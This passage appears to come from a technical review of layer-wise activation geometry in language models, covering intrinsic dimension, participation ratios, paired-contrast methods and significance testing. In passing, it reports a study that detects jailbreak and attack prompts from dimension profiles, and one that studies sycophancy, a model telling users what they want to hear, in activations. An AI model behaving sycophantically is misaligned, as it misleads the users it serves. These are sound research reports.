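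- When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each corpus, the dimension stayed low in every layer.
- Untrained models had no peak. In Pythia, it grew over the course of training.
- Small classifiers trained on each layer learned to detect swapped neighbouring words, out-of-place words and clauses in the wrong order. Their accuracy generally levelled off within the peak and stayed high afterwards.
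- The length of a sentence became harder to read from the activations at the start of the peak or shortly before it.

OPT is the most useful comparison because its classifiers also levelled off at a later layer, and it kept information about sentence length into later layers. The changes in dimension and content therefore occurred together.

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) found a similar rise and fall in six smaller models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The rows were all the tokens of some Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 per layer. TwoNN gave peaks between 19.2 and 22.1, although the models' widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. An estimator that uses more neighbours gave peaks of 23 to 30, falling to between 11 and 17 at the final layer. Mabrok calls this shape an hourglass, although the curve is highest in the middle. Cheng and colleagues, however,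 found that the peak grew with model size within the Pythia family, but less than the width did.

### Entropy within a prompt falls in the middle layers

*Layer by Layer* reports a trough. It measures "prompt entropy", the uncentred matrix-based entropy of the token representations in one prompt. In models that predict the next token, this entropy showed a pronounced drop in the middle layers, which the paper calls a compression valley. In BERT, which predicts masked words from the text on both sides, it changed much less with depth. Transformers that generate images piece by piece also had a valley, so the paper attributes it to the training objective rather than to language.

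The valley also appears in newer models. In *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), the entropy of Qwen3-4B started high, fell, and then rose to a maximum at layer 28. Llama 3.1 8B followed the same pattern, with a sharp drop after the first layer and a maximum near layer 27. The study uses high entropy to choose a useful layer, but only from the second half of the network, because entropy is also high in the first layer.

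Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, measured anisotropy as the share of variance along the largest principal direction. They pooled Wikipedia tokens into batches of at least 4,096 and subtracted the mean. In all the decoders they examined, including models from the GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon families, anisotropy followed a bell-shaped curve that peaked in the middle layers. Encoders such as BERT had a flatter curve. A peak in this measure of anisotropy usually means a trough in the participation ratio (PR).

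### Participation ratios rise late in some models and stay level in others

Oskin computed the PR of centred activations in 12-layer models of the GPT-2 small class. In the five usable models, it fell to roughly ten in the middle layers and rose to seventy or more at the output. The four failed runs had quite different curves. In one, the PR was between one and five in the early layers, while in another it exceeded 130 in the middle. An unusually high or low PR can therefore be a sign of a failed run, at least with this training recipe.

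A PR of ten also limits how much of the variance a single direction can hold. Since the squared shares add up to 1/PR, the largest share is at most 1/√10, or about 32%. The trough in these models is therefore much milder than the near-total collapse onto one direction that a massive activation can cause. But one direction could still lower the PR considerably. If it held 30% of the variance, the PR of the remaining directions would be 49.

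*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* scales every residual vector to the same length before computing the covariance. Across five network depths, PR and entropy effective rank started lower in the ordinary networks than in NAG, the norm-agnostic version. They then rose late in the ordinary networks, as described in the first section, while NAG's curves stayed comparatively level.

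However, NAG's total variance fell with depth. Since all the vectors have the same length, lower variance means a longer mean vector, so the vectors point more towards a shared direction. They still vary along about as many directions around the mean. NAG therefore becomes more anisotropic in the older sense, but not much more so in the eigenvalue sense.

### Differences in method that can reverse the curve

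The following table lines up the main studies. Subtracting a mean doesn't affect the local measures, because it leaves the distances between points unchanged.

| Study | One row is | Mean | Measure | Could a very long first token dominate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | the average token of a protein or image | no effect | local | no, tokens are normalised first | early peak, then a low stretch |
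| Cheng and colleagues | the last token of a text | no effect | local | no, it is not in the matrix | peak |
| Mabrok | any token | no effect | local | no, other tokens keep their neighbours | peak |
| *Layer by Layer* | a token of one prompt | kept | global | yes | trough |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | a token of one prompt | kept | global | yes | trough |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | any token | removed | global | yes, if the batch contains it | peak in anisotropy |
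| Oskin | any token | removed | global | only partly, at a PR of ten | mild trough, late rise |
| Ordinary networks in *Scaling Adaptive Depth* | a token scaled to fixed length | removed | global | no | low at first, late rise |

The first token can turn a peak into a trough on its own. Suppose a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens of length 1, which spread evenly over 10 directions in an early layer, 50 in a middle layer and 10 in a late layer. The first token has a direction to itself and becomes very long in the middle:

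| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the first token | 1 | 100 | 5 |
| Uncentred PR with the first token | 10.2 | 1.02 | 9.6 |
| Uncentred PR without the first token | 10 | 50 | 10 |

The ordinary tokens vary most in the middle layer, but the participation ratio of the full matrix is lowest there. Subtracting the prompt's mean would barely raise it, because a single row with a large norm stays large after centring.

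Pooling many texts doesn't solve the problem either. If each text is 512 tokens long, a batch of 4,096 tokens contains eight first tokens. If their activation vectors were all 100 times as long as the others and pointed the same way, they would account for about 95% of the variance after centring. A nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension would hardly change, because the other 4,088 tokens would keep the same neighbours. This could explain why Razzhigaev and colleagues found the variance most concentrated in the middle layers while Mabrok found the highest dimension there. Both studies pool tokens from Wikipedia and include GPT-2 and OPT models.

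Local and global measures can also change in opposite directions without any outlying token. A normally distributed cloud with equal variance in 10 directions has both a PR and an intrinsic dimension of 10. If a layer changes the variance to 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 29 others, the intrinsic dimension rises to 30 but the PR falls to 1.7.

The reverse seems to happen near the output of small GPT-2-type models. In Oskin's models, the PR rises from about 10 to 70 or more, while Mabrok's second estimate for GPT-2 falls from 23 to 11. The two results come from different training runs and samples, but they are compatible. If the final states formed 71 small clusters, one for each of 71 likely next tokens, all equally large and equally far apart, the differences between clusters would give a PR of about 70, while the intrinsic dimension would depend only on the variation within each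 cluster.

The result also depends on what each row of the matrix represents, because tokens within a prompt can become more alike while different prompts become easier to tell apart. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* compares tokens at the same position in 262,144 passages and finds that entropy in Llama 3.2 1B increases with depth. Its entropy values come from a trained autoencoder, so they aren't comparable with matrix-based entropy. But because the method measures differences between texts, a trough in entropy within prompts doesn't contradict its result.

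When the PR is computed across texts, centring can turn a trough into a peak. Suppose the last-token vectors of many texts have a total variance of 1 in each of three layers, spread evenly over 10 directions in the first layer, 50 in the second and 10 in the third. The centred PR is then 10, 50 and 10, with a peak in the middle layer. If the vectors also share a mean of length 10 in the middle layer only, at right angles to those 50 directions, the uncentred PR is 10, 1.02 and 10, with a trough there instead.

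### Disagreements that remain

These differences in method are enough to explain how Llama 3 8B can have both a peak and a trough, but they don't show what a prompt's ordinary tokens do in the middle layers. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the massive activation, much of the entropy returned, but some concentration remained. Oskin's milder trough and the low early values of the ordinary networks in *Scaling Adaptive Depth* also suggest that variance is concentrated in relatively few directions before the last layers. Measuring the centred PR within prompts, excluding tokens with extreme norms, would test this directly.

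Researchers also disagree about where meaning emerges. Valeriani and colleagues place it in the low stretch after the peak, while Cheng and colleagues place it in the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because they used the last token instead of the average over tokens, and trained classifiers instead of nearest neighbours.

The choice of test could matter a great deal. Suppose two classes are 4 units apart along one direction, and the points of each class vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A linear classifier can use that one direction alone, so it sorts about 98% of the points correctly however many other directions there are. Nearest neighbours depend on every direction. The gap between the classes adds 16 to the average squared distance between points of different classes. With 5 directions, 16 is 2.5 times the standard deviation of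 squared distances within a class, but with 100 directions it is only 0.6 times. A nearest-neighbour test therefore favours layers of low dimension, even when a classifier could already find the same information in the layers where dimension peaks.

Both studies could be right about their own tests, because the models may represent a property at the peak and later remove unrelated variation, which would make neighbours more alike. The studies also used very different data, so testing this explanation would require applying both methods to the same language model.

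The results on training conflict more directly. Razzhigaev and colleagues averaged the intrinsic dimension over all layers in several models, including Pythia 2.8B, and found that it rose sharply early in training and then declined. Cheng and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of Pythia 6.9B increased in every layer until the end of training. In a protein model, Valeriani and colleagues found that the peak formed first and the later layers compressed afterwards. The average could fall in that case while the peak still grew, but this doesn't fit the growth in every layer that Cheng and colleagues found. The Pythia results might differ because Razzhigaev and colleagues pooled all tokens and used each point's two nearest neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues used last tokens and much larger neighbourhoods.

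### Building abstractions and then producing an answer

Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the stage at which a model completes its first full analysis of the text. On this view, the last token's vector has to represent many independent properties of the preceding text, such as grammar, topic and tone, which the later layers use to predict the next token. Shuffled text has fewer such properties, which would explain the low dimension of its representations.

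Their comparison of different models also supports this. They used information imbalance, which finds each point's nearest neighbour in one space and measures how close that neighbour is to the point in another. The value is close to 0 when the neighbours match and close to 1 when they are unrelated. Values were low between layers within the peaks of different models, so a text tended to have similar neighbours in each model. The same layers were poor predictors of the neighbours in their own model's first layer, as one would expect if they depended less on surface wording.

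An earlier peak was also associated with better next-token prediction across 15 combinations of model and corpus, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's relative depth and the prediction error. The peak's height correlated more weakly with the error (−0.46), and this correlation was not significant at the 5% level. The 15 points come from only five models, and OPT is the only one with a late peak, so the correlation with depth may be largely due to OPT.

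This evidence is correlational, and Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that remove layers or limit their dimension. Oskin provides some relevant evidence, but for the PR rather than intrinsic dimension. A training penalty that pushed every layer towards the read-out cut the PR in the earlier layers from about 25 to 14, while perplexity and scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the normal range. Inserting a rotation during training roughly doubled the PR, and performance was again normal. If intrinsic dimension behaves similarly, a high peak could accompany good processing without being necessary for it.

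Whether later layers appear to compress the text into an answer also depends on the measure. Intrinsic dimension falls after the peak, but Oskin's participation ratio rises as the last layers produce the prediction. A model has to distinguish many possible next tokens, so its answers needn't be confined to a few directions.

### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide the network according to how tokens exchange information. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention is spread over many tokens and mixes their content. From about 20% to 85% of depth, many heads attend mostly to the first token, which contributes almost nothing to their output, so these heads effectively switch off. In the remaining layers, the token norms become more equal, attention shifts to nearby tokens, and the model refines its prediction.

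The strongest evidence for this account is the timing. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured mixing by the entropy of the attention weights, which was high in the early layers and dropped sharply when massive activations appeared. In Pythia 410M, this happened at layer 5 regardless of the text. During training, the massive activation, the entropy trough and the attention sinks emerged together around step 1,000.

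The account could also explain why text embeddings often work best when taken from middle layers, while text generation needs the full depth. It is broadly consistent with the layer-skipping experiments of Csordás and colleagues, in which the second half of the network had little effect on later tokens. But in those experiments the main change occurred near the middle, not at 20% or 85% of the depth.

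The evidence supports the claims about attention better than the claim that these layers compress information. A single token with a very large activation norm is enough to produce the trough, and the intrinsic dimension of last-token representations, measured across different texts, peaks in many of the same layers. Tokens could exchange less information in this phase even if each token holds as much as before.

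### An information bottleneck

An information bottleneck is a stage that keeps what a task requires and discards the rest. *Layer by Layer* uses this idea to explain why compressed middle layers can be so useful. It tested activations on 32 embedding tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking, and some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly all of them. The best intermediate layer was often near the middle and was 2% to 16% better on average, depending on the model.

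*Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.43 between the entropy of Llama 3 8B's intermediate layers and its performance on MMLU, and interprets this as a sign that compression helps the model discard irrelevant detail. Prompt length could also produce this correlation, because a long prompt raises the entropy by diluting the first token, and longer questions may be harder.

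Matrix-based entropy doesn't measure how much information the activations hold about the text, so a low value in the middle layers is weak evidence that the model has discarded anything.

The classifiers trained by Cheng and colleagues are better evidence for selective forgetting. As the intrinsic dimension rose, they became worse at recovering a sentence's length and the words it contained, but better at detecting errors of grammar and meaning. A bottleneck should have this effect, but here the dimension was rising, not falling. Information about individual words also became easier to recover after the peak. Attention may have copied it back to the last token from earlier positions, so the network as a whole had probably not lost it.

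### A by-product of norms

The troughs may instead reflect the lengths of vectors more than what the vectors represent. The first-token theorem and ablation make this the best-supported explanation for the deep trough within prompts.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth* proposes a different role for norms in the late rise of the PR. It hypothesizes that ordinary layers turn the vectors by unintended amounts because they can't match their updates to the length of each token's vector, and that these errors build up over many layers and spread the variance over more directions. The flat PR curves in NAG fit this hypothesis. They also show that a network can produce predictions without a sharp rise in its PR, so not every language model needs Oskin's late expansion.

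NAG differs from the ordinary networks in other ways, such as its gates and weaker attention sinks, and any of these could flatten the curve. The paper scales all vectors to the same length before measuring, so the late rise can't simply come from a few long vectors dominating the matrix.

Norms are a much weaker explanation for the peak in intrinsic dimension. The estimate depends on ratios between distances, which don't change when every vector grows by the same factor. Cheng and colleagues also leave the first token out of their matrix. The same trained models lose most of the peak when the words are in random order.

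## Locating the layers where a change of input is represented

To find the layers that represent a particular property, such as whether a sentence makes sense, researchers compare activations at each layer between texts that differ only in that property. A depth profile of ordinary text doesn't show which layers these are.

### Difference vectors

The starting material is a set of n matched pairs, for example a plausible and an implausible version of each sentence. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the states of the two versions of pair i at one layer, read at the same token position. The difference vector is

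δᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ.

Whatever the two versions have in common, such as topic and format, largely cancels. Let δ̄ be the average difference vector, and Cᵤ and Cᵥ the covariance matrices of the two versions. Each layer then gives three numbers:

- the relative size of the shift, |δ̄|² / (tr Cᵤ + tr Cᵥ)
- the common share, which is |δ̄|² divided by the average of |δᵢ|²
- the participation ratio (PR) of the difference vectors

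Norms grow with depth, so dividing by the spread makes layers comparable. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, call the first quantity the signal-to-noise ratio. The common share is 1 if every pair changes by the same vector and close to 0 if the changes are unrelated.

A shift can be small and still be consistent across pairs. Suppose each version has a total variance of 100, nearly all of it due to topic, so that the differences within pairs have a total variance of only 1. If the average shift has a squared length of 1, its relative size is 1/200, but its common share is 0.5. If the differences are long but their common share is low, each pair changes in its own way, as expected if the layer mainly represents which words changed.

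For unrelated changes, the common share across n pairs is about 1/n by chance, or 3% for 30 pairs. The average cosine between the difference vectors of different pairs avoids this bias. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) computes it for 30 English sentences and their French versions. The average cosine was highest at layer 1, declined through the middle layers, partly recovered at layers 22 to 25 and dropped again at layer 31. An early maximum makes sense for this contrast because the words themselves reveal the language.

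Pairing can reveal information that other methods miss. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) took 77 arithmetic questions and made 137 families of ten prompts that differed only in the last digit of one number. A probe trained across questions on the state of the last prompt token identified that digit with an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.27, against 0.10 for guessing. Subtracting each family's mean first, which is the equivalent for ten versions of taking the difference between two, raised the average accuracy to between 0.79 and 0.88 in three models and to at least 0.92 in a fourth. The original states already represented the digit, but its effect was small compared with the differences between questions.

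### Centring deletes the shared shift

Subtracting the mean before computing the PR is a sensible default for a layer's states, and Oskin and Guda both do it. But the mean of the difference vectors is the effect under study, so subtracting it would remove that effect.

Suppose that every pair shifts by the same vector of squared length 1, and that noise with a total variance of 1 is spread evenly over 100 directions, including that of the shift. Without centring, the eigenvalue along the shift is 1.01 and the other 99 are 0.01 each. The PR is therefore

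2² / (1.01² + 99 × 0.01²) = 4 / 1.03 = 3.9.

Centring removes the shift and leaves 100 equal eigenvalues, so the participation ratio is 100. It would also be 100 if the change of input had no consistent effect.

| Squared length of the shared shift | Common share | Uncentred PR | Centred PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 100 |

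If these rows were successive layers, the uncentred PR would fall steeply as the model began to represent the change, while the centred PR would stay flat. The uncentred PR cannot exceed 1/s², where s is the common share. The centred PR is still useful for describing how pairs deviate from the average shift, so it is best to report both, along with the common share.

The common share can also miss an effect. If half the pairs shift by a vector and the other half by its opposite, the mean shift and the common share are both zero, but without noise the uncentred PR is 1. This happens when the pairs are ordered inconsistently, for instance when some go from singular to plural and others the reverse.

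Like the centred PR, intrinsic dimension isn't affected by a shared shift. This may partly explain why it was a weak predictor in a study by Bhattarai and Alhanai. They computed several measures on pairs of desired and undesired answers in six models and 38 datasets, and tested how well each predicted whether adding the average difference vector would change the model's answers. The signal-to-noise ratio had correlations of 0.69 to 0.82 with this effect, but the TwoNN dimension of the differences had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.39. Across all models, the TwoNN correlation fell to 0.07 after they controlled for layer.

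The PR of the differences also shouldn't be compared directly with the PR of the states. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) gives the relevant identity:

Cov(u − v) = Cov(u) + Cov(v) − Cov(u, v) − Cov(v, u).

Taking differences mostly cancels the directions in which the two versions vary together, and these are often the highest-variance directions. For example, states with a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 50 others have a PR of 2.2. If the paired states have a correlation of 0.99 in the high-variance direction and none in the others, their differences have a variance of 2 in all 51 directions and a PR of 51. The paper compared states and paired differences by entropy effective rank, computed from conceptors (soft projections onto the directions that activations occupy). The differences had a higher rank in all 21 combinations of model and target behaviour.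 A high dimension count for the differences may therefore only mean that pairing has removed the dominant topic directions.

Some changes of input need more than one direction to represent them. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) fitted a single average direction and a 20-dimensional subspace to some groups of texts, then measured how much of another group's average difference each covered. The gap in coverage between the two rose and fell with depth in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. At two fixed depths, the study also replaced the average direction with the best of twelve candidates, chosen on the original groups. The chosen direction did worse than the average in 28 cases and tied with it in four, so a more elaborate fit may not generalise better.

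### Semantic violations in Phi-2

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou used the PR for this kind of search. They ran their 1,520 template sentences, half of them with an implausible final noun, through Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They joined the token vectors of each sentence end to end instead of taking difference vectors, computed the PR separately for plausible and implausible sentences, and compared the two curves.

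They also trained a classifier at each layer to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. Its only input was a single number, the average of all the sentence's rescaled activations. They scored it by AUC, averaged over five cross-validation folds. AUC is the probability that a random implausible sentence receives a higher value than a random plausible one, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding the median, variance, skewness or kurtosis of the activations did not reliably improve the score.

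| Layers | Participation ratio | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | higher for implausible sentences, by at most 1.9 (layer 5) | not significantly above chance |
| 12 | the two curves meet | not significantly above chance |
| 18–30 | slightly lower for implausible sentences on average | significant, with a peak AUC of 0.723 at layer 22 |

The peak AUC was 0.723, with a standard error of 0.014. If the scores of both groups were normally distributed with equal variance, their averages would be about 0.84 standard deviations apart, so the groups still overlapped a good deal.

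Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suggest that the early difference arises because the model spreads its activity over more directions while it processes conflicting cues, and that the later reversal occurs as it settles on an interpretation. They compare the late signal with the N400, a brain response to unexpected words, but caution that similar timing doesn't imply a similar mechanism.

The PR and the classifier measure unrelated properties, so they can indicate different layers, and neither curve is a more sensitive version of the other. If every implausible sentence were shifted by the same vector, a classifier could separate the groups perfectly while their PRs stayed equal. Two groups could also have the same average but very different PRs.

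The early PR difference may be due to the choice of final nouns rather than to plausibility, because in the first layers the state of the final noun mostly reflects the noun itself. If words such as "sunlight" and "gravity" are more varied than "bread" and "murals", the implausible sentences will have a higher PR even in a model that can't detect anything odd about them. The study also didn't test the PR difference for significance, so both the difference of 1.9 and the crossover at layer 12 could be noise.

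The single-number classifier makes the lack of a signal in layers 1 to 17 hard to interpret. Phi-2 uses causal attention, so every token before the final noun has the same state in both versions of a sentence, and averaging over all tokens dilutes the few states that can differ. The average also measures the state along only one fixed direction. Without rescaling, that direction would be (1, 1, …, 1), and Phi-2's LayerNorm removes the component along it before each sublayer. Rescaling the coordinates changes the direction, but not in a way that relates it to plausibility. A classifier given the full vector might succeed at much earlier layers, but it could do so by memorising the two lists of nouns, so it would need to be tested on nouns that were not in its training data.

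The significance test treats five cross-validation scores as independent, although their training sets overlap. The paper describes its 1,000 permutations as sign flips "across layers". If each layer received its own random sign, the permuted data would lose the similarity between neighbouring layers, and almost any long run of good scores would look significant. Flipping whole folds would preserve that similarity but allow only 32 patterns, too few for a p-value below 0.01. The safest conclusion is that the average activation differs moderately between the two groups somewhere in the later half of the model. This difference could come from implausibility or from the choice of nouns.

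### Intrinsic dimension and sentence structure

Better-matched sentences are available for syntax. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension of LLM representations* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares simple and complex constructions in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In its main contrast, the two sentences differ only in their conjunctions. For example, "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" joins equal clauses, and replacing "and" with "that" puts the second clause inside the first. This example is shortened, and the full sentences have four clauses.

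They applied TwoNN to the last-token states of each construction separately and repeated the measurement on five sets of sentences. Their reference point was each model's peak in intrinsic dimension on ordinary Wikipedia text, where Cheng and colleagues had found that probes for grammar and meaning are most accurate.

| Change | Pairs per set | Where the complex version had the higher dimension |
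|---|---|---|
| "and" to "that" | 10,000 | usually from the general peak, or just before it, onwards |
| relative clause at the end to relative clause in the middle | 10,000 | mostly before the general peak; the order reversed afterwards in four models |
| clear to ambiguous attachment of a relative clause | 2,176 | slightly higher at most depths |

The reversal in the second row probably depends on where the sentence ends. The last token belongs to the embedded clause in "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", but to the main clause in "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting". Baroni and colleagues checked this with sentences that also have a relative clause in the middle but are easier to process, and found no raised dimension after the peak, which fits the explanation.

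The effect of "that" was clear with four clauses, weaker with three, and small or absent with two. Because the effect depends on nesting, it is good evidence that structure matters. However, replacing "and" with "or", which keeps the structure the same, also raised the dimension in five of the six models. The dimension was still lower with "or" than with "that", so a change of conjunction doesn't explain the whole effect, but part of the difference between "and" and "that" could come from the word itself.

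Like the method in the Phi-2 study, this one compares the shapes of two clouds, not the shift between them. It can show that a construction makes sentences differ from one another in more ways, but it would miss a construction that a model represents by a constant shift, because that changes neither dimension. Baroni and colleagues therefore also measured information imbalance, which compares nearest neighbours in the two sets. For the "and" and "that" sentences, it stayed below about 0.1 at nearly all depths, so most neighbours matched. In five models, from about the layer where the dimensions diverged, the neighbours of "that" sentences predicted those of their "and" partners better than the reverse. This is what one would expect if the nested "that" sentences contained the same information plus the relation between the clauses.

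### Task format, decisions and types of prompt

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) varied how a model learns a task rather than what a sentence means. They used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, covering 57 subjects. They compared models given the question alone, models given five solved examples before the question, and fine-tuned models given the question alone. They fine-tuned each model until its accuracy was similar to its accuracy with five examples, so that they could compare the two ways of learning at similar performance.

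In Llama 3 8B, intrinsic dimension peaked near layer 16 in all three conditions, reaching 14 for the plain question, 16.5 with examples and 21 after fine-tuning. Doimo and colleagues clustered the last-token states and compared the clusters with known categories, using an index that is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. With five examples, the clusters matched the subjects best around layers 3 and 4, where the index reached 0.82. For the plain question, it stayed below 0.27. After the middle of the network, the index for matching the answer letters was about 0.25 in the fine-tuned model but stayed below 0.05 with examples. The peak in intrinsic dimension separates two groups of layers here, but it is not where the conditions differ most in content. The prompts with examples are also much longer, which may contribute to their differences.

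In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) looked for the layer at which a model settles on an answer. They measured intrinsic dimension in 28 models on several multiple-choice datasets, both for the output of each feed-forward sublayer and for the residual stream after it. They also applied the read-out to the residual stream at each layer and computed its accuracy. The dimension of the feed-forward outputs typically rose to a peak and then fell, while that of the residual stream changed more smoothly. On MMLU, the sharpest increase in accuracy always came after the feed-forward peak.

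That order is weak evidence of a connection, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it is correlational. If dimension usually peaks in the middle layers and answers usually emerge in late ones, the answers will follow the peak even if the two are unrelated. A better test would be whether answers also emerge later in models whose dimension peaks later. The pattern also changed with the task. On arithmetic questions, accuracy in the larger Pythia models began to rise after the dimension of the residual stream had reached a low point, not a peak.

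The curve of dimension across layers can also describe a prompt. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) measured the intrinsic dimension of each prompt's token representations at every layer of Llama 3 8B. The team then trained a linear classifier on these values to separate malicious from harmless prompts, using up to 3,000 of each per dataset.

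| Dataset | Accuracy, 500–1,000 tokens | Accuracy, 100–200 tokens | Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Jailbreak | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Attack | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The classifier reached about 85% accuracy on the attack dataset using only the layers up to the middle of the network. But the harmless half of that dataset comes from the Pile and isn't matched to the attacks, so the classifier could be separating instructions from ordinary documents. Viswanathan and colleagues also found that prompts the model predicts poorly tend to have a higher dimension, which gives the classifier another cue unrelated to malice. Their cross-dataset tests showed some transfer, but the classifier could also have achieved this by detecting genre. The study supports using the profile to sort prompts, but it doesn't show where a model represents harmful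 intent.

In the same study, shuffling a prompt's words raised the dimension of the token representations within that prompt, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling lowered the dimension of last-token states across texts.

### Permuting pair labels and correcting for many layers

If the change of input has no effect, the labels within a pair are interchangeable, and swapping them turns δᵢ into −δᵢ. This gives a test that needs no assumptions about the distribution of the activations:

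1. Compute the common share, or another measure, at every layer.
2. Choose a random subset of pairs and reverse their difference vectors, using the same subset at every layer. Recompute the measure, and repeat this several thousand times.
3. Standardise each layer's values by the mean and standard deviation of its permuted values, and keep the largest standardised value from each permutation.
4. For each layer, the corrected p-value is the fraction of these maxima that are at least as large as the observed value. Adding one to both counts avoids a p-value of zero.

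Taking the maximum across layers corrects for the number of layers tested. Testing 32 independent layers at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 81% of the time. In practice, layers are correlated, and reversing the same pairs in every layer preserves that correlation. Standardising stops layers with more variable measures from dominating the maximum.

A cluster test adds up the evidence over neighbouring layers, which helps it detect weak effects that last for many layers. However, a significant cluster only shows that there is an effect somewhere. Its edges depend on the threshold for including a layer, so the cluster at layers 18 to 30 in Phi-2 doesn't establish that the effect begins at layer 18. Resampling the pairs and recording the onset or peak each time would indicate how uncertain its location is.

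This permutation test can't be applied to the uncentred PR of the differences, because δᵢδᵢᵀ is the same for δᵢ and −δᵢ, so reversing a pair doesn't change it. The centred PR does change. In the earlier example, reversing random pairs makes the mean nearly zero, so centring no longer removes the shift and the centred PR falls from 100 to about 3.9. To test whether two conditions have different PRs, one can subtract each condition's mean, swap the sentences within random pairs and recompute the difference between the PRs.

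A null distribution that assumes unrelated activations point in random directions would be too narrow. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured cosines between updates of adjacent Llama layers for different tokens. Their standard deviation was 0.033, about twice the value expected for random directions at a width of 4,096. A cosine of −0.1 is therefore about three standard deviations from the mean, rather than the more than six that random directions would imply.

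### Held-out pairs and controls for words and length

Fitting a direction and measuring the effect along it on the same pairs exaggerates the effect. The two steps therefore need separate data, with both members of a pair on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the training example most similar to a test sentence may be its partner, which has the opposite label. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) splits its minimal pairs this way, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) keeps all translations of a mathematics problem together when it divides 7,500 problems in half. If a study also chooses the best layer, it needs further pairs to estimate the size of the effect there.

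The stability of a direction is worth checking separately. *From Stories to Features* (2026) splits each concept's stories in half, computes an average difference vector from each half, and takes the cosine between the two vectors. A low cosine would mean that the direction depends heavily on which stories were sampled. The check won't reveal a confound such as a difference in sentence length, because it would appear in both halves.

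Sentence length should be matched in tokens, because words of equal length can split into different numbers of tokens. Word frequency is harder to match, but crossing the words removes the problem. For the Phi-2 sentences, one could use every noun in both conditions:

| | bread | murals |
|---|---|---|
| The baker bakes … | plausible | implausible |
| The painter creates … | implausible | plausible |

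Each noun now appears equally often in plausible and implausible sentences, so its frequency, length and meaning can't distinguish the conditions. If a state is just the sum of one part for the subject and verb and another for the noun, adding the two plausible states and subtracting the two implausible ones gives zero. The result is exactly zero in the embedding layer. A consistent non-zero result at a later layer must come from the combination of the noun with the subject and verb.

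Shalev Merin uses the same logic to look for computed values. He compares a probe of the model's state with one that receives only separate copies of the inputs. If the state only stores both inputs, the first probe should do no better than the second. He also changes an irrelevant number and a colour word, and both changes leave readable traces at the last prompt token. A difference there therefore doesn't show that the model has computed anything from the changed input.

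When crossing isn't possible, control pairs give a useful baseline. The inputs in a control pair differ in an equally long word but not in the property, such as two plausible endings for the same sentence. The layers of interest are those where the real pairs have a larger common share than the control pairs.

### Why the peak isn't the layer of origin

The residual stream carries differences forward. Subtracting the layer equation for one member of a pair from that for the other gives

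δ(l+1) = δ(l) + Δf(l),

where Δf(l) is the difference between their updates. A difference at layer 20 is therefore the sum of the difference in the embeddings and everything that the layers before it added.

Suppose layer 5 adds a shift of length 2, and each of the next 15 layers adds 0.2 in the same direction. The shift is longest after layer 20, at 5, although layer 5 contributed ten times as much as any other layer. The size of a shift relative to the ordinary spread of activations can also peak late without any new contribution, if later layers reduce that spread.

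Measuring Δf(l) directly shows which layers add to the difference. Measuring after each sublayer gives finer detail. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* does this for the entropy effective rank of the tokens in a prompt, at the layer where compression is strongest in two models. On average, attention raised the rank by 5.4% (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 10.6%), and the feed-forward sublayer then lowered it by 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). Attention raised the rank and the feed-forward sublayer lowered it in all six combinations of model and dataset. Measuring only after the whole layer would have shown little change.

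The sublayer that first writes a difference at the last token may not have computed that difference. If the two texts differ in an earlier word, their states differ at that word from the embedding onwards, and attention can copy the difference to later positions. Tracking δ at every position from the changed word to the end helps to distinguish copying from new processing.

A difference can also become visible in the activations well before the layer where it affects the prediction. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared three kinds of sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, with a neutral baseline. The activations were perfectly separated at layer 18, and about 40% of the variance in their deviations from the baseline was in directions shared by all three kinds. The predictions from the read-out stayed almost identical to the baseline until layer 22, began to diverge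 sharply at layer 23, and differed most at layers 32 and 33. Perfect separation is easy to obtain with few samples in thousands of dimensions, so layer 18 may not be special. Researchers have to change the activations themselves to find out which layers the output depends on.

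## Testing by intervention whether the located layers matter

To test whether a model uses a direction or a layer, researchers change the activations there and measure the effect on the output. Almost any large change will damage a model, so the result means little without a control that changes the activations by the same amount in some other way.

### Variance and effect on the output

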